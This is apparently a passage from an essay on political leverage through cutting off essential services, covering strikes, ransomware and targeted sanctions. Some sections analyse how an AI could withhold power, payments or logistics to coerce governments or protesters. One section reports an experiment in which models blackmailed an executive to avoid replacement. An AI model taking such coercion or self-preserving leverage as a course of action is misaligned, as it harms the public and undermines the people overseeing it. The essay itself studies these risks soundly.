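The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) was a small committee of Protestant workers who wanted to bring down Northern Ireland's new Executive, in which unionists shared power with Irish nationalists. *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) reports that the miners' success in forcing an election had increased the committee's faith in electricity as a political weapon.

When the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) called a general strike on 15 May 1974, most people went to work as usual. But power workers had cut the electricity supply to 60% by lunchtime, and factories sent their staff home. Armed loyalist groups blocked roads and frightened many other workers into leaving. Anderson calls the stoppage a lock-out rather than a strike. Within a week, generation had fallen to 40% of normal according to the Department of Commerce's official review, *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974),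 or to about a third according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*.

The government's emergency plan assumed that soldiers would do the less skilled jobs in the power stations while the technical managers stayed on, but middle managers at the main stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops came in. After the strike, the Army looked into training soldiers for every vital job and thought this would take at least two years and might still not be enough.

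The UWC also controlled petrol, through the tanker drivers and the roadblocks, and issued permits to people it considered essential. The Department of Commerce complained that the UWC's list included doctors but overlooked the hospital staff they relied on. People who went to the UWC's headquarters to ask for fuel pointed out such mistakes, which made the UWC more competent and strengthened its authority.

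On 27 May soldiers seized 21 petrol stations and an oil refinery. Refinery workers walked out, and the UWC announced that the Army would now have to supply bread and milk as well, and that Ballylumford, the power station generating most of the remaining electricity, would close at midnight. The Executive's leader, Brian Faulkner, resigned the next day after the British government refused to negotiate with the strikers. The UWC had demanded new elections but got direct rule from London.

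Loyalist paramilitaries killed 39 civilians during the two weeks of the cutoff, 33 of them with car bombs in the Republic of Ireland. Melaugh gives most weight to the strike leaders' success in using many Protestants' alienation. But alienation and intimidation were not enough by themselves. Loyalists called another general strike in 1977, but the Ballylumford workers refused to join and it failed.

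### How the miners lost in 1984–85

Margaret Thatcher had served in Heath's cabinet and was determined not to repeat his defeats. In 1977 Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative MP, had proposed stockpiling coal at power stations, arranging imports and fitting stations to burn oil as well. Her government still gave way to the miners over pit closures in February 1981, when stocks were too low for a long strike. By October 1983 the power stations held a record 34 million tonnes of coal, according to History Today's *How the Miners’ Strike Was Lost*.

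The next strike against pit closures began in March 1984. Hughes's figures for 1972 imply that power stations burned about 260,000 tons of coal a day. At that rate, the stockpile of 34 million tonnes would last about 130 days. The strike lasted almost a year, so the stockpile alone cannot explain the strikers' defeat. Many miners, especially in Nottinghamshire, kept working because their union had not held a national ballot, and their coal was crucial to the defeat, according to History Today. Nicholas Jones' *Thatcher's promise to fight the enemy within* reports that Thatcher also secretly ordered more oil-fired and nuclear generation.

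Together these measures kept reserves from running out. Power stations still had 15.5 million tonnes of coal on 26 August, the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). Nicholas Jones' *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners' strike* reports that the head of the electricity board promised Thatcher that supplies would last until June 1985. According to a press report on the Orgreave Truth and Justice Campaign's website, the government had a plan for 4,500 military drivers to move 100,000 tonnes of coal a day, but never had to use it.

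The government also wanted less of the coal the miners were withholding, since it planned to close pits that mined coal at a loss. The government won, but the strike added £2.75 billion to public borrowing and reduced national output by about 1% in 1984. In December 1984, Gallup found that 26% of people sympathised with the miners and 51% with their employers, compared with 57% and 19% in February 1972.

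The miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement, and many had lost a year's pay. Government papers from after the strike discussed cutting more than 50,000 jobs by 1990, according to Nicholas Jones' *No gloating over Arthur Scargill's defeat*.

### How American air traffic controllers lost in 1981

About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981 for higher pay and a 32-hour week, although federal law forbade them to strike. Air traffic control cannot be stockpiled, so the government could not rely on stored supplies during the strike. President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000. Polls showed that most Americans sided with him.

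Supervisors, non-strikers and several hundred military controllers took over at once. The aviation authority limited flights at busy airports, and within days most scheduled flights were running again. Rebuilding the full workforce took years, but Reagan only needed enough controllers to keep a reduced service going while new ones trained, and many passengers could drive or postpone their trips. Military controllers could help because the armed forces already ran their own airfields, whereas the British Army had no comparable experience of running a national power system.

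### Did coal give workers political power?

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped workers win the vote and the welfare state. Coal travelled from a limited number of mines along a few railways and canals, so miners, railwaymen and dockers acting together could cut off a country's energy. Miners also worked underground in small groups, where managers could not watch them closely.

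Producing energy from oil takes fewer workers than producing the same amount from coal, and oil workers work above ground under supervision. Oil moves by pipeline and tanker, and a company can often send a tanker elsewhere if workers at one port strike. Mitchell argued that American planners encouraged Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its miners.

The historian Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2021), a study of Fushun in Manchuria, gives reason to doubt how far Mitchell's argument applies. Fushun was once the largest coal mine in East Asia, and it served Japanese imperial and later Chinese Communist rule without bringing its miners comparable political power. This limits Mitchell's argument but does not refute it, because he did not claim that coal produces democracy by itself. Miners in Britain could use their position partly because they were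 free to organise.

Oil has bottlenecks too. The UWC controlled Northern Ireland's petrol supply through tanker drivers. A British government report of January 1973, which Hughes describes, named oil distribution as an area where a few workers held great power. Mitchell's contrast fits crude oil shipped across oceans better than petrol delivered to filling stations.

### Where the leverage goes when software does the work

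Earlier machinery often made the remaining workers harder to replace. The 1973 report found that amateurs could no longer do some of the jobs that volunteers had done in the general strike of 1926. AI could have the opposite effect because it might also do the specialists' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. They also expect firms and workers to invest less in skills AI seems likely to take over, even before it can, which would leave fewer people able to step in later.

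Whoever can stop the software gains the leverage that workers lose only when too few workers remain to replace it. In the earlier example, an AI planned 3,000 lorry trips a day and a human dispatcher could plan 40. While the hauliers employ 75 dispatchers, the lorries keep running if either the dispatchers or the AI stop work, because the other can plan every trip. If the hauliers then dismiss 65 dispatchers to save money, the remaining ten can no longer replace the AI, and whoever can stop it has the leverage that the dispatchers had before it arrived.

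The hauliers themselves could have the leverage, if they run and maintain the software on their own machines, or it could belong to a supplier that can disable the software remotely. The AI itself would have the leverage only if its operators could not retrain or replace it in time.

Automation could also remove the defence that worked against Kapp. He needed utility workers and civil servants to cooperate, and they refused. If software did their jobs, a usurper who controlled the software would not need their cooperation.

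### An AI compared with strikers

An AI has no living expenses, though its owner may lose fees during a strike. A government could therefore not wait for the AI to run out of savings and return to work, as it could with the miners.

Many countries protect lawful strikers from dismissal or lawsuits. An AI has no such protection, and its operator may retrain or delete it for refusing a task. This difference matters less than it seems, because legal protection has not determined which strikes succeed. The Ulster Workers' Council brought down a government without a lawful trade dispute, and the American air traffic controllers lost mainly because Reagan could replace enough of them.

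An AI demanding power stations would probably get little public sympathy. In 1972 many people thought miners did hard, dangerous work for poor pay, and an AI could make no such appeal. But it might still persuade people to blame their government. Before the UWC strike, a loyalist politician told the Assembly that any hardship from power cuts would be the fault of the minister who decided how to share out the remaining electricity. Anderson reports that by the end of the strike a large proportion of Protestants blamed the Executive for the damage.

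Copies of one AI might act together more easily than miners, because they share the same training and could all refuse for the same reason. But they would also need to be far more united. A miner who kept working in 1984 produced only one miner's coal, whereas operators with enough computers could duplicate a single willing copy of the scheduling AI until it was planning every trip in the region.

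## Ransomware against hospitals, pipelines and cities

Unlike strikers, criminals can stop a service they don't run by using ransomware, software that blocks access to data or systems until the victim pays. The security firm GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 organisations that criminals publicly named as victims between July and September 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

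### What the victim has to decide

Ransomware usually encrypts the victim's files so that only someone with the right key can read them. The criminals then set a price and a deadline. In May 2019, attackers demanded 13 bitcoin, worth about $76,000, from Baltimore to unlock all its computers. They told the city that the price would rise by $10,000 a day after the fourth day, and that it would lose the data permanently after the tenth.

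A victim with usable backups can restore its files without the key. Even with the key, staff have to unlock the machines and check that the criminals can't return, so paying only shortens the recovery. In an invented example, a hospital loses £1 million a day and needs 20 days to rebuild from backups but 12 with a working key. If there is an 80% chance that the key works, the key is worth £6.4 million on average, and the hospital might pay £5 million for it. If better backups cut the rebuild to 15 days, the key is worth only £2.4 million, and the hospital does better to refuse to pay £5 million.

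Many ransomware victims both pay the ransom and restore their data from backups. In a survey for Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 66% of organisations whose data was encrypted recovered it from backups and 48% paid. Only 2% got nothing back, so at least 16% did both.

Backups don't protect against the separate threat to publish stolen data. Criminals may copy patient records or contracts before locking any files, or without locking any. A victim facing both threats has to judge whether to trust the criminals' promises that the key will work and that they will delete their copies.

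### Two payments and four refusals

| Victim | Demand | Paid? | Disruption and recovery | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2019 | About $76,000 | No | House sales stopped for about two weeks, and water bills were late for months | Estimated cost of $18 million |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About $4.4 million | Yes | Pipeline shut for five days | Thousands of filling stations ran dry |
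| Ireland's health service, 2021 | Reportedly $20 million | No | Four months to restore nearly all systems, with a free key | Hospitals cancelled appointments and delayed cancer treatment |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | $10 million, then $20 million | No | Tax and customs systems down for about two months | Delays to trade and errors in public wages |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $22 million paid | Yes | Main services down for weeks, some for months | Cost its owner about $3 billion |
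| Synnovis, 2024 | Reportedly $50 million | No | Months to rebuild blood testing | More than 11,000 postponed appointments and operations |

Criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline in case the attack spread. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee in June 2021 that he had decided to pay the ransom because he wanted every available tool for restarting the pipeline. The decryption key the company received worked only partly. Drivers filled their tanks in a panic, which worsened the shortage and meant the public felt it before most of the missing fuel would have reached them. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin paid.

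The attack on Ireland's health service comes closest to testing how much a decryption key helps victims recover. The government refused to pay, but six days after the attack the criminals handed over the key for free, while still threatening to publish patients' data. They never gave a convincing reason. Even with the key, the health service took until September to restore 99% of its applications. According to PwC's independent review, published that December, recovery without the key would have taken considerably longer and some data would probably have been lost for good. The key therefore helped, but a government that had paid $20 million on the first day would still have faced months of disruption.

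Change Healthcare handles insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. When a ransomware attack halted its services in February 2024, pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions and doctors went unpaid. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of UnitedHealth, which owns Change, told Congress that he had decided to pay the ransom and that the company had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health providers. Change still had to rebuild much of its system after paying, because the attack had also disabled its backups. In April a second criminal group said it had the stolen data and demanded more money. The breach exposed information about roughly 190 million people.

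Ransomware disrupted Synnovis, which tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The hospitals still had their surgeons, beds and operating theatres, but they could not match blood for transfusions at the usual speed. They relied on type O blood, which is safe for most patients, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. The criminals published the stolen data after about two weeks. Much like the inhabitants of Leningrad during the siege, the people waiting for operations had no say in the decision that affected them, which was whether Synnovis would pay.

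### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

It is hard to prove that an attack killed a particular patient. In 2020 ransomware disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to a hospital in another city instead. Prosecutors dropped a homicide inquiry because they could not show that the delay had caused her death. In the Synnovis case, King's College Hospital concluded in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors in a patient's death.

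The statistical study *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) used American Medicare billing records from 2016 to 2021 to compare hospitals before and after ransomware attacks with hospitals that were not attacked. Admissions fell by about a fifth in the first week of an attack. Ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere during an attack, which could distort the death rate, so the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when it began. About 3 in 100 of these patients would normally have died there, but about 4 in 100 did during an attack. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. This estimate excludes younger patients and anyone who died after being sent elsewhere.

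Ransomware attacks on hospitals also strain nearby ones. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments near a hospital group that ransomware disabled for four weeks. The departments treated 47 confirmed strokes during those weeks, compared with 22 in the four weeks before. A related study of cardiac arrests at the same hospitals found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% among people whose hearts had stopped before they arrived. It covered only a few dozen patients, so the size of that fall is very uncertain.

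Not every attack measurably raises deaths. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared activity at English hospitals that WannaCry infected in 2017 with normal levels and found fewer admissions but no rise in mortality. But the worst disruption lasted only about a week, and hospital deaths are a crude measure of harm.

### How many victims pay

Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, has the longest record of how often victims pay. Victims paid in about 85% of its cases in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. The share was 28% in early 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025). It reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), then rose slightly.

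The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis traces ransom payments in cryptocurrency and compares them with the attacks that criminals claim. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports its payment rates as 78.9% for 2022, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. Part of the steep fall in 2025 reflects a 50% rise in claimed attacks, which would have cut the rate to about 43% even if the same number of victims had paid. Chainalysis also identifies some payments late, so the 2025 rate may rise. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis raised its total for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million. A similar correction to the number of payments in 2025 would lift the rate to about 32%, half the 2024 rate.

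Verizon recently found that 69% of ransomware victims in the breaches it examined refused to pay (Trent, 2026, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*). GuidePoint also has recent figures, but they come from only a few dozen negotiations.

| Source | Victims counted | Earlier rate | Latest rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients | About 85% (2019) | 23% (Q3 2025), lower in Q2 2026 | Misses victims who pay or recover without its help |
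| Chainalysis | Attacks that criminals claim | 78.9% (2022) | 28.8% (2025) | Claims may be false and often omit payers; recent payments are incomplete |
| Sophos | Surveyed firms of 100–5,000 staff with encrypted data | 26% (2020) | 48% (2026) | Leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything |
| GuidePoint | Its negotiation clients | 50% of 18 (Q3 2025) | 21% of 29 (Q3 2026) | Very small sample of severe cases, many with insurance |
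| Verizon | Breaches it examined | – | About 31% (2026) | Covers only breaches that reached its investigators or partners |

Unlike the other sources, Sophos reports a payment rate that has nearly doubled since 2020, but that rate excludes organisations that had no data encrypted, which were 44% of those in its 2026 survey. If 48% of the other 56% paid, that is 27% of all organisations attacked, close to the figures from Chainalysis and Verizon. The same calculation gives 39% for 2024, so Sophos' data also show a fall over the past two years, though a smaller one than the other sources show.

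Ransom payment rates vary widely by sector. Sophos found that, among organisations whose data was encrypted, 72% of local and state governments paid, compared with 45% of health care providers and 32% of retailers. This suggests that public bodies face more pressure to restore services quickly. Baltimore and Costa Rica are well known for refusing to pay, but the survey suggests that cities that quietly pay may be more typical.

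### Promises from criminals

A gang that attacks hundreds of organisations has a reason to keep its word, because future victims will not pay if past ones got nothing. Criminals often unlock a few files for free to show that the decryption key works. Negotiators record which gangs keep their word, so even an anonymous gang can build a reputation under the name it uses.

A reputation like that did not protect Change Healthcare. The group it paid, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, had lost some of its websites in an FBI operation two months before the attack. It pretended that police had closed it down and disappeared with the $22 million. That was 55 times the median ransom payment of $400,000 that Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports for the third quarter of 2026, so ALPHV had little reason to give up the money to protect its reputation.

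The attackers are also often separate from the group that supplies the software and collects the money. In the Change case, someone claiming to be the attacker complained that ALPHV had kept the whole ransom. That person said they still had the data, which then turned up with the second group. Pauly described the same problem with allies in coercion between states.

A promise to delete stolen data is weaker than a promise to supply a decryption key, because the victim can test a key. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Coveware notes that many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a financial incentive to keep its word. For years no leak had contradicted that advice. The software company Klue was attacked in June 2026, and after a reported payment, a different criminal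 group turned out to have samples of its customers' data. Later that year someone leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which named several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

Victims of data theft have learned from this and now pay less often. In 2021, when theft without encryption was new, about a quarter of the victims of one large campaign paid, according to an estimate in Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). Many did not know what the criminals had taken and hoped that paying would end the problem. The payment rate for data theft alone was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware sells help with these incidents, so it has an interest in warning against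 unreliable promises. It also expects some gangs to go back to disrupting their victims' systems, where the results of a payment are more predictable.

Ransomware gangs sometimes break their promises without acting in bad faith. In January 2020, a gang stopped replying to one of Coveware's clients for weeks, then said that a virus had made its whole team sick and that it could no longer deliver. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse until the pandemic spread. It now thinks the gang was probably working where the outbreak began.

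### Why money is easier to give up than power

Paying a ransom gives the criminals little new leverage over the victim, whereas handing over the region's power stations would give a coercer more. Colonial still owned its pipeline after paying. Experts told The Record that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again, but a company can spend the next year improving its backups.

Money is also easy to divide, so victims can negotiate the amount. Among organisations that told Sophos both the initial demand and what they paid, 51% paid less than the criminals had first asked. Blount and Witty could each approve a payment themselves, and an insurer may cover part of it. A government might need a vote in parliament to hand over public infrastructure, and it could not buy insurance against losing self-government.

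Ransomware groups attack to make money and usually don't seek changes in law or policy. A large public disruption can hurt them. Soon after fuel ran short in 2021, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack announced that it only wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. Within a week, it said it was closing under pressure from the United States.

Conti, the gang that attacked both Ireland and Costa Rica, once used political language. In May 2022 it urged Costa Ricans to demand that their government pay, and said it meant to overthrow the government if the ransom went unpaid. President Rodrigo Chaves, who had already declared a national emergency, still refused. No uprising followed, even after another gang's attack forced public hospitals to reschedule tens of thousands of appointments. The security company AdvIntel argued that Conti was already breaking up and wanted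 publicity more than the ransom. If so, this was hardly a serious attempt at political coercion, but it still doesn't support the idea that such attacks turn people against their rulers.

Victims may refuse to pay even a small ransom. Baltimore refused to pay $76,000 and ended up with about $18 million in costs and lost revenue. Mayor Jack Young said the city would have had to check and rebuild its systems even if it had paid, and had no guarantee that the decryption key would work. Officials also worried that paying would encourage more attacks. Atlanta had also refused to pay a ransom of about $51,000 the year before.

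### AI agents in the attacks of 2026

AI is making these attacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reports "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to attack software combined with cheap, capable models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

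The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, dates such campaigns against critical infrastructure to at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A presidential order requires the FBI to use the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), listed energy and health care among the sectors affected.

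Neither warning shows that AI agents have stopped an essential service. The FBI describes attacks that end in data theft, but it names no victims and gives no count, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out. But the NCSC's annual review warned that AI-powered ransomware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026).

Faster attacks could change the bargaining between attackers and victims even if the demands stay the same. Hinton describes a campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. GuidePoint expects more losses among organisations that were once too small to be worth a criminal's time. If one attacker locked the systems of 300 hospitals on the same day, the hospitals would compete for the same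 few repair specialists, and each would take longer to recover than if it had been hit alone.

In all these attacks, AI is the criminals' tool. People still choose the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Claude helped decide how much to ask for and drafted the ransom notes, but the criminal wanted the money and could have called off the threat, so the victims were bargaining with a person.

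An AI makes the demand itself when it wants something for itself and no person can settle on its behalf. Arresting the criminals would not end such a threat. The closest evidence is *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025. It gave 16 models control of an email account at an invented company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and the threat was to expose a secret rather than stop a service.

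## Cutting off individuals instead of whole populations

A targeted cutoff stops a service only for chosen people, and each of them can get it back by obeying. When a whole population is cut off, one person's obedience does not restore that person's service. A ransomware attack on a hospital similarly hurts patients whatever they do, because none of them can pay the ransom or make the hospital pay it.

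### One million people and a thousand organisers

Suppose 50,000 people in a city of one million are blocking the roads to its power stations because the government is about to hand the stations to an AI. A thousand organisers arrange the shifts, food and transport. The AI already controls the city's payments. It can cut off everyone until the blockade ends, or cut off only the organisers and reconnect each one who quits.

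The inequality c < (p − q) × h can describe one protester's choice as well as a government's. The harm she would suffer from losing her payments is h, and c is what she would lose by going home, such as her self-respect and her friends' good opinion. The chance that she loses her payments is p if she stays and q if she goes home. Let h be 100 for everyone, and let c be spread evenly from 0 to 100 among the protesters.

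Under a collective cutoff, a single protester who leaves might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the blockade. The right-hand side is then 0.01, and only about five of the 50,000 protesters have a c that low. Even if most protesters would rather end the blockade and have their payments back, almost nobody gains by leaving on their own.

If the AI cuts off only the organisers, p might be 0.9 and q 0.1. The right-hand side rises to 80, and about 800 of the thousand organisers quit. If each organiser keeps 50 people on the roads, the blockade shrinks from 50,000 people to 10,000, although 99.9% of the city never lost anything. Some of the remaining 200 organisers may then quit too, because they are less willing to suffer for a failing blockade. But other protesters might take over the organisers' work, and the AI would have to identify them.

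Supporters can also help the organisers hold out, because for each person cut off from payments, 999 others can still pay. In a collective cutoff, nobody has a working account to lend. If friends bought the organisers' food and paid their bills, h might fall to 30 and the right-hand side to 24, so only about 240 would quit. The AI could respond by threatening to cut off anyone who helped.

The example leaves out the government, which could end a collective cutoff by giving in. It also leaves out neighbours, who might press the protesters to go home or blame the attacker instead, as sometimes happens under mass deprivation. Targeting individuals is most useful to a controller that needs many separate people to obey.

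### What a controller needs in order to target people

| What it needs | How automation can supply it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A service tied to identity | Personal accounts, logins and tickets linked to identity documents | Cash, borrowed cards and shared accounts |
| Knowledge of who did what | Software that searches payment records, phone locations and camera footage | Borrowed phones, and people with similar names or faces |
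| Power to exclude one person without harming others | A rule that rejects one account or meter | Joint accounts and shared homes |
| A way back after compliance | Automatic reconnection when a record changes | Outdated lists, and errors that nobody corrects |

The AI that schedules lorries in the food-delivery case could not target the organisers, because it has data on which shop each lorry supplies but not on who eats the food. It could only punish a whole neighbourhood. If it also controlled payments, it could stop one customer from buying food, unless she had cash or someone else shopped for her.

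Misidentification would be a serious problem even for accurate software. Suppose 1,000 of the city's million residents are organisers, and the AI's software correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would pick out 990 organisers and 9,990 other people. These errors would hardly weaken the organisers' incentive to quit, since quitting would still cut their risk of being cut off from 99% to 1%. But the AI would have angered about ten innocent people for every organiser it caught, and they could not regain their payments by quitting because they had never organised anything.

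### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of the year the United States had also sanctioned two deputy prosecutors and eight judges, all of whom had either ruled in the Gaza case or authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could have included Americans, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Sanctioning of Law* (2025).

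The American government says the ICC has no authority over the United States or Israel because neither has joined it. The court says it can try crimes committed on its members' territory regardless of the suspect's nationality, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge under US sanctions, lost all her credit cards and her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts. Her European bank closed her account within days, although American law did not directly bind it. *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty* quotes her as saying that even euro payments between two European banks could fail, because banks automatically reject transfers to and from people under sanctions. Expedia cancelled a hotel booking in France hours after the French judge Nicolas Guillou made it. He told journalists that at 50 he still remembered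 how to live offline, but that similar sanctions on a 25-year-old would be "a true civil death" (Corlin, 2026, *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare*).

Khan also lost his Microsoft e-mail, according to Associated Press reporting repeated in Quell's *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process leading to the official's "disconnection", but had never suspended its services to the court itself. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in his evidence and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct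 US sanction evidence*.

Both sides agree that the disconnection followed the sanctions, but they dispute who carried it out. If the court did it to protect everyone else's accounts, the threat to the institution was enough to make it cut off its own prosecutor.

The judges showed little sign of giving in. On 15 December 2025 the appeals judges ruled against Israel again, and three days later the United States sanctioned two of them. Judges Kimberly Prost and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza vowed that the sanctions would not affect their work, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). Khan did lose his post, in a vote that Kravik and Hale (2026) discuss in *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor*. But he had been on leave since May 2025 during an inquiry into alleged misconduct, which he denied, so his departure is not evidence that the sanctions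 worked.

The judges had no clear way to get the sanctions lifted, because they had already cast the votes for which Washington was punishing them and none of them could withdraw a warrant alone. The threat of sanctions was better suited to deterring other people. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the court, could not do his job on the Darfur investigation because his boss, Khan, was under sanctions. He sued, and the US Treasury gave him a licence to continue. Such licences have not covered cases against Americans or Israelis.

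The German law professor Kai Ambos suspects that the sanctions have also discouraged governments and officials from getting involved in the Netanyahu case. He points out that Germany put forward no candidate for the next election of judges. This is weak evidence at most, because the German government said its priority was winning a seat on the UN Security Council.

In August 2026 the United States sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the whole court but issued a 180-day licence for essential operations. Xinhua reports that the licence was meant to give member states time to show progress on American concerns. These sanctions came with a deadline and an apparent way out, but they threatened every employee, including those who had nothing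 to do with Gaza.

The promise that the sanctions would end if the International Criminal Court dropped its cases was weak. Quell's *'Piece by piece'* (2026) describes the sanctions as part of a campaign to dismantle the court, and a court that expects to be dismantled anyway has no reason to drop a case. The court said it would carry on. ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that it had already stopped using Microsoft's software. Van den Berg's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that its member states met on 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions before they take full effect on 7 April 2027.

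American judges have weakened the threat that sanctions pose to people who help the International Criminal Court (ICC). Earlier rulings gave constitutional free-speech protection only to the individual plaintiffs, but in November a judge extended it to all Americans, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026). Three ICC judges are also suing to overturn the sanctions against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

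### Canada's frozen accounts

In late January 2022, lorry drivers and other protesters against pandemic restrictions occupied central Ottawa, while some blocked border crossings. The Canadian government declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day it required banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in the illegal protests, with no court order needed, and protected the banks from lawsuits. Police supplied names, and banks froze more than 200 accounts holding about C$7.8 million.

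This case resembled the example of the thousand organisers. The government said it wanted people to leave, and the banks began unfreezing accounts within about a week. The occupation ended quickly, but police also cleared the streets between 18 and 20 February and arrested nearly 200 people. Some protesters probably left to protect their money, but nobody can say how many would have stayed without the police operation.

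The government argued that it needed the freezes to end unlawful blockades without more force. Protesters and civil liberties groups said the freezes had punished people without a hearing. Some accounts were joint, so spouses who had not protested also lost access to their money.

A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency, but criticised the lack of a clear procedure for unfreezing accounts. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the threshold had not been met, that the declaration was therefore unreasonable, and that the freezes had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the protesters had regained access to their accounts.

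### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America stopped handling payments to it. PayPal said WikiLeaks had broken its rules against encouraging illegal activity. WikiLeaks said the companies had acted under political pressure. American politicians had publicly urged firms to stop serving WikiLeaks, but the Treasury said in January 2011 that it lacked the evidence to put the group on a sanctions list.

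WikiLeaks reported that the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. In October 2011 it suspended publishing to focus on raising money, but it released new material that December and large collections of e-mails in 2012. Supporters gave through other channels, including bitcoin, which worked somewhat like cash. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to reopen one route for donations.

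The payment blockade limited WikiLeaks' capabilities but did not change its aims. The companies also never publicly offered to restore payments if WikiLeaks stopped publishing, so the blockade was mostly denial, and any coercion was at most implied.

### Travel restrictions on Chinese debtors

China's restrictions on people who defy court judgments offer the clearest way to regain access. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has kept a public list of people who, in a court's view, could obey a judgment but refuse to. People on the list cannot buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains. Because Chinese travellers need identity documents to buy these tickets, the booking system can reject one person and still sell to others. A debtor who pays should be removed from the list within three working days.

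By the end of 2018 the system had blocked about 17.5 million air ticket purchases and 5.5 million train ticket purchases, according to official figures. About 3.5 million people on the list had met their obligations by then. Some would have paid anyway, and the figures include no comparison group, but the restrictions probably changed many people's behaviour. Debtors were usually told to pay a fixed sum that a court could verify, and paying it gave the court no new power over them.

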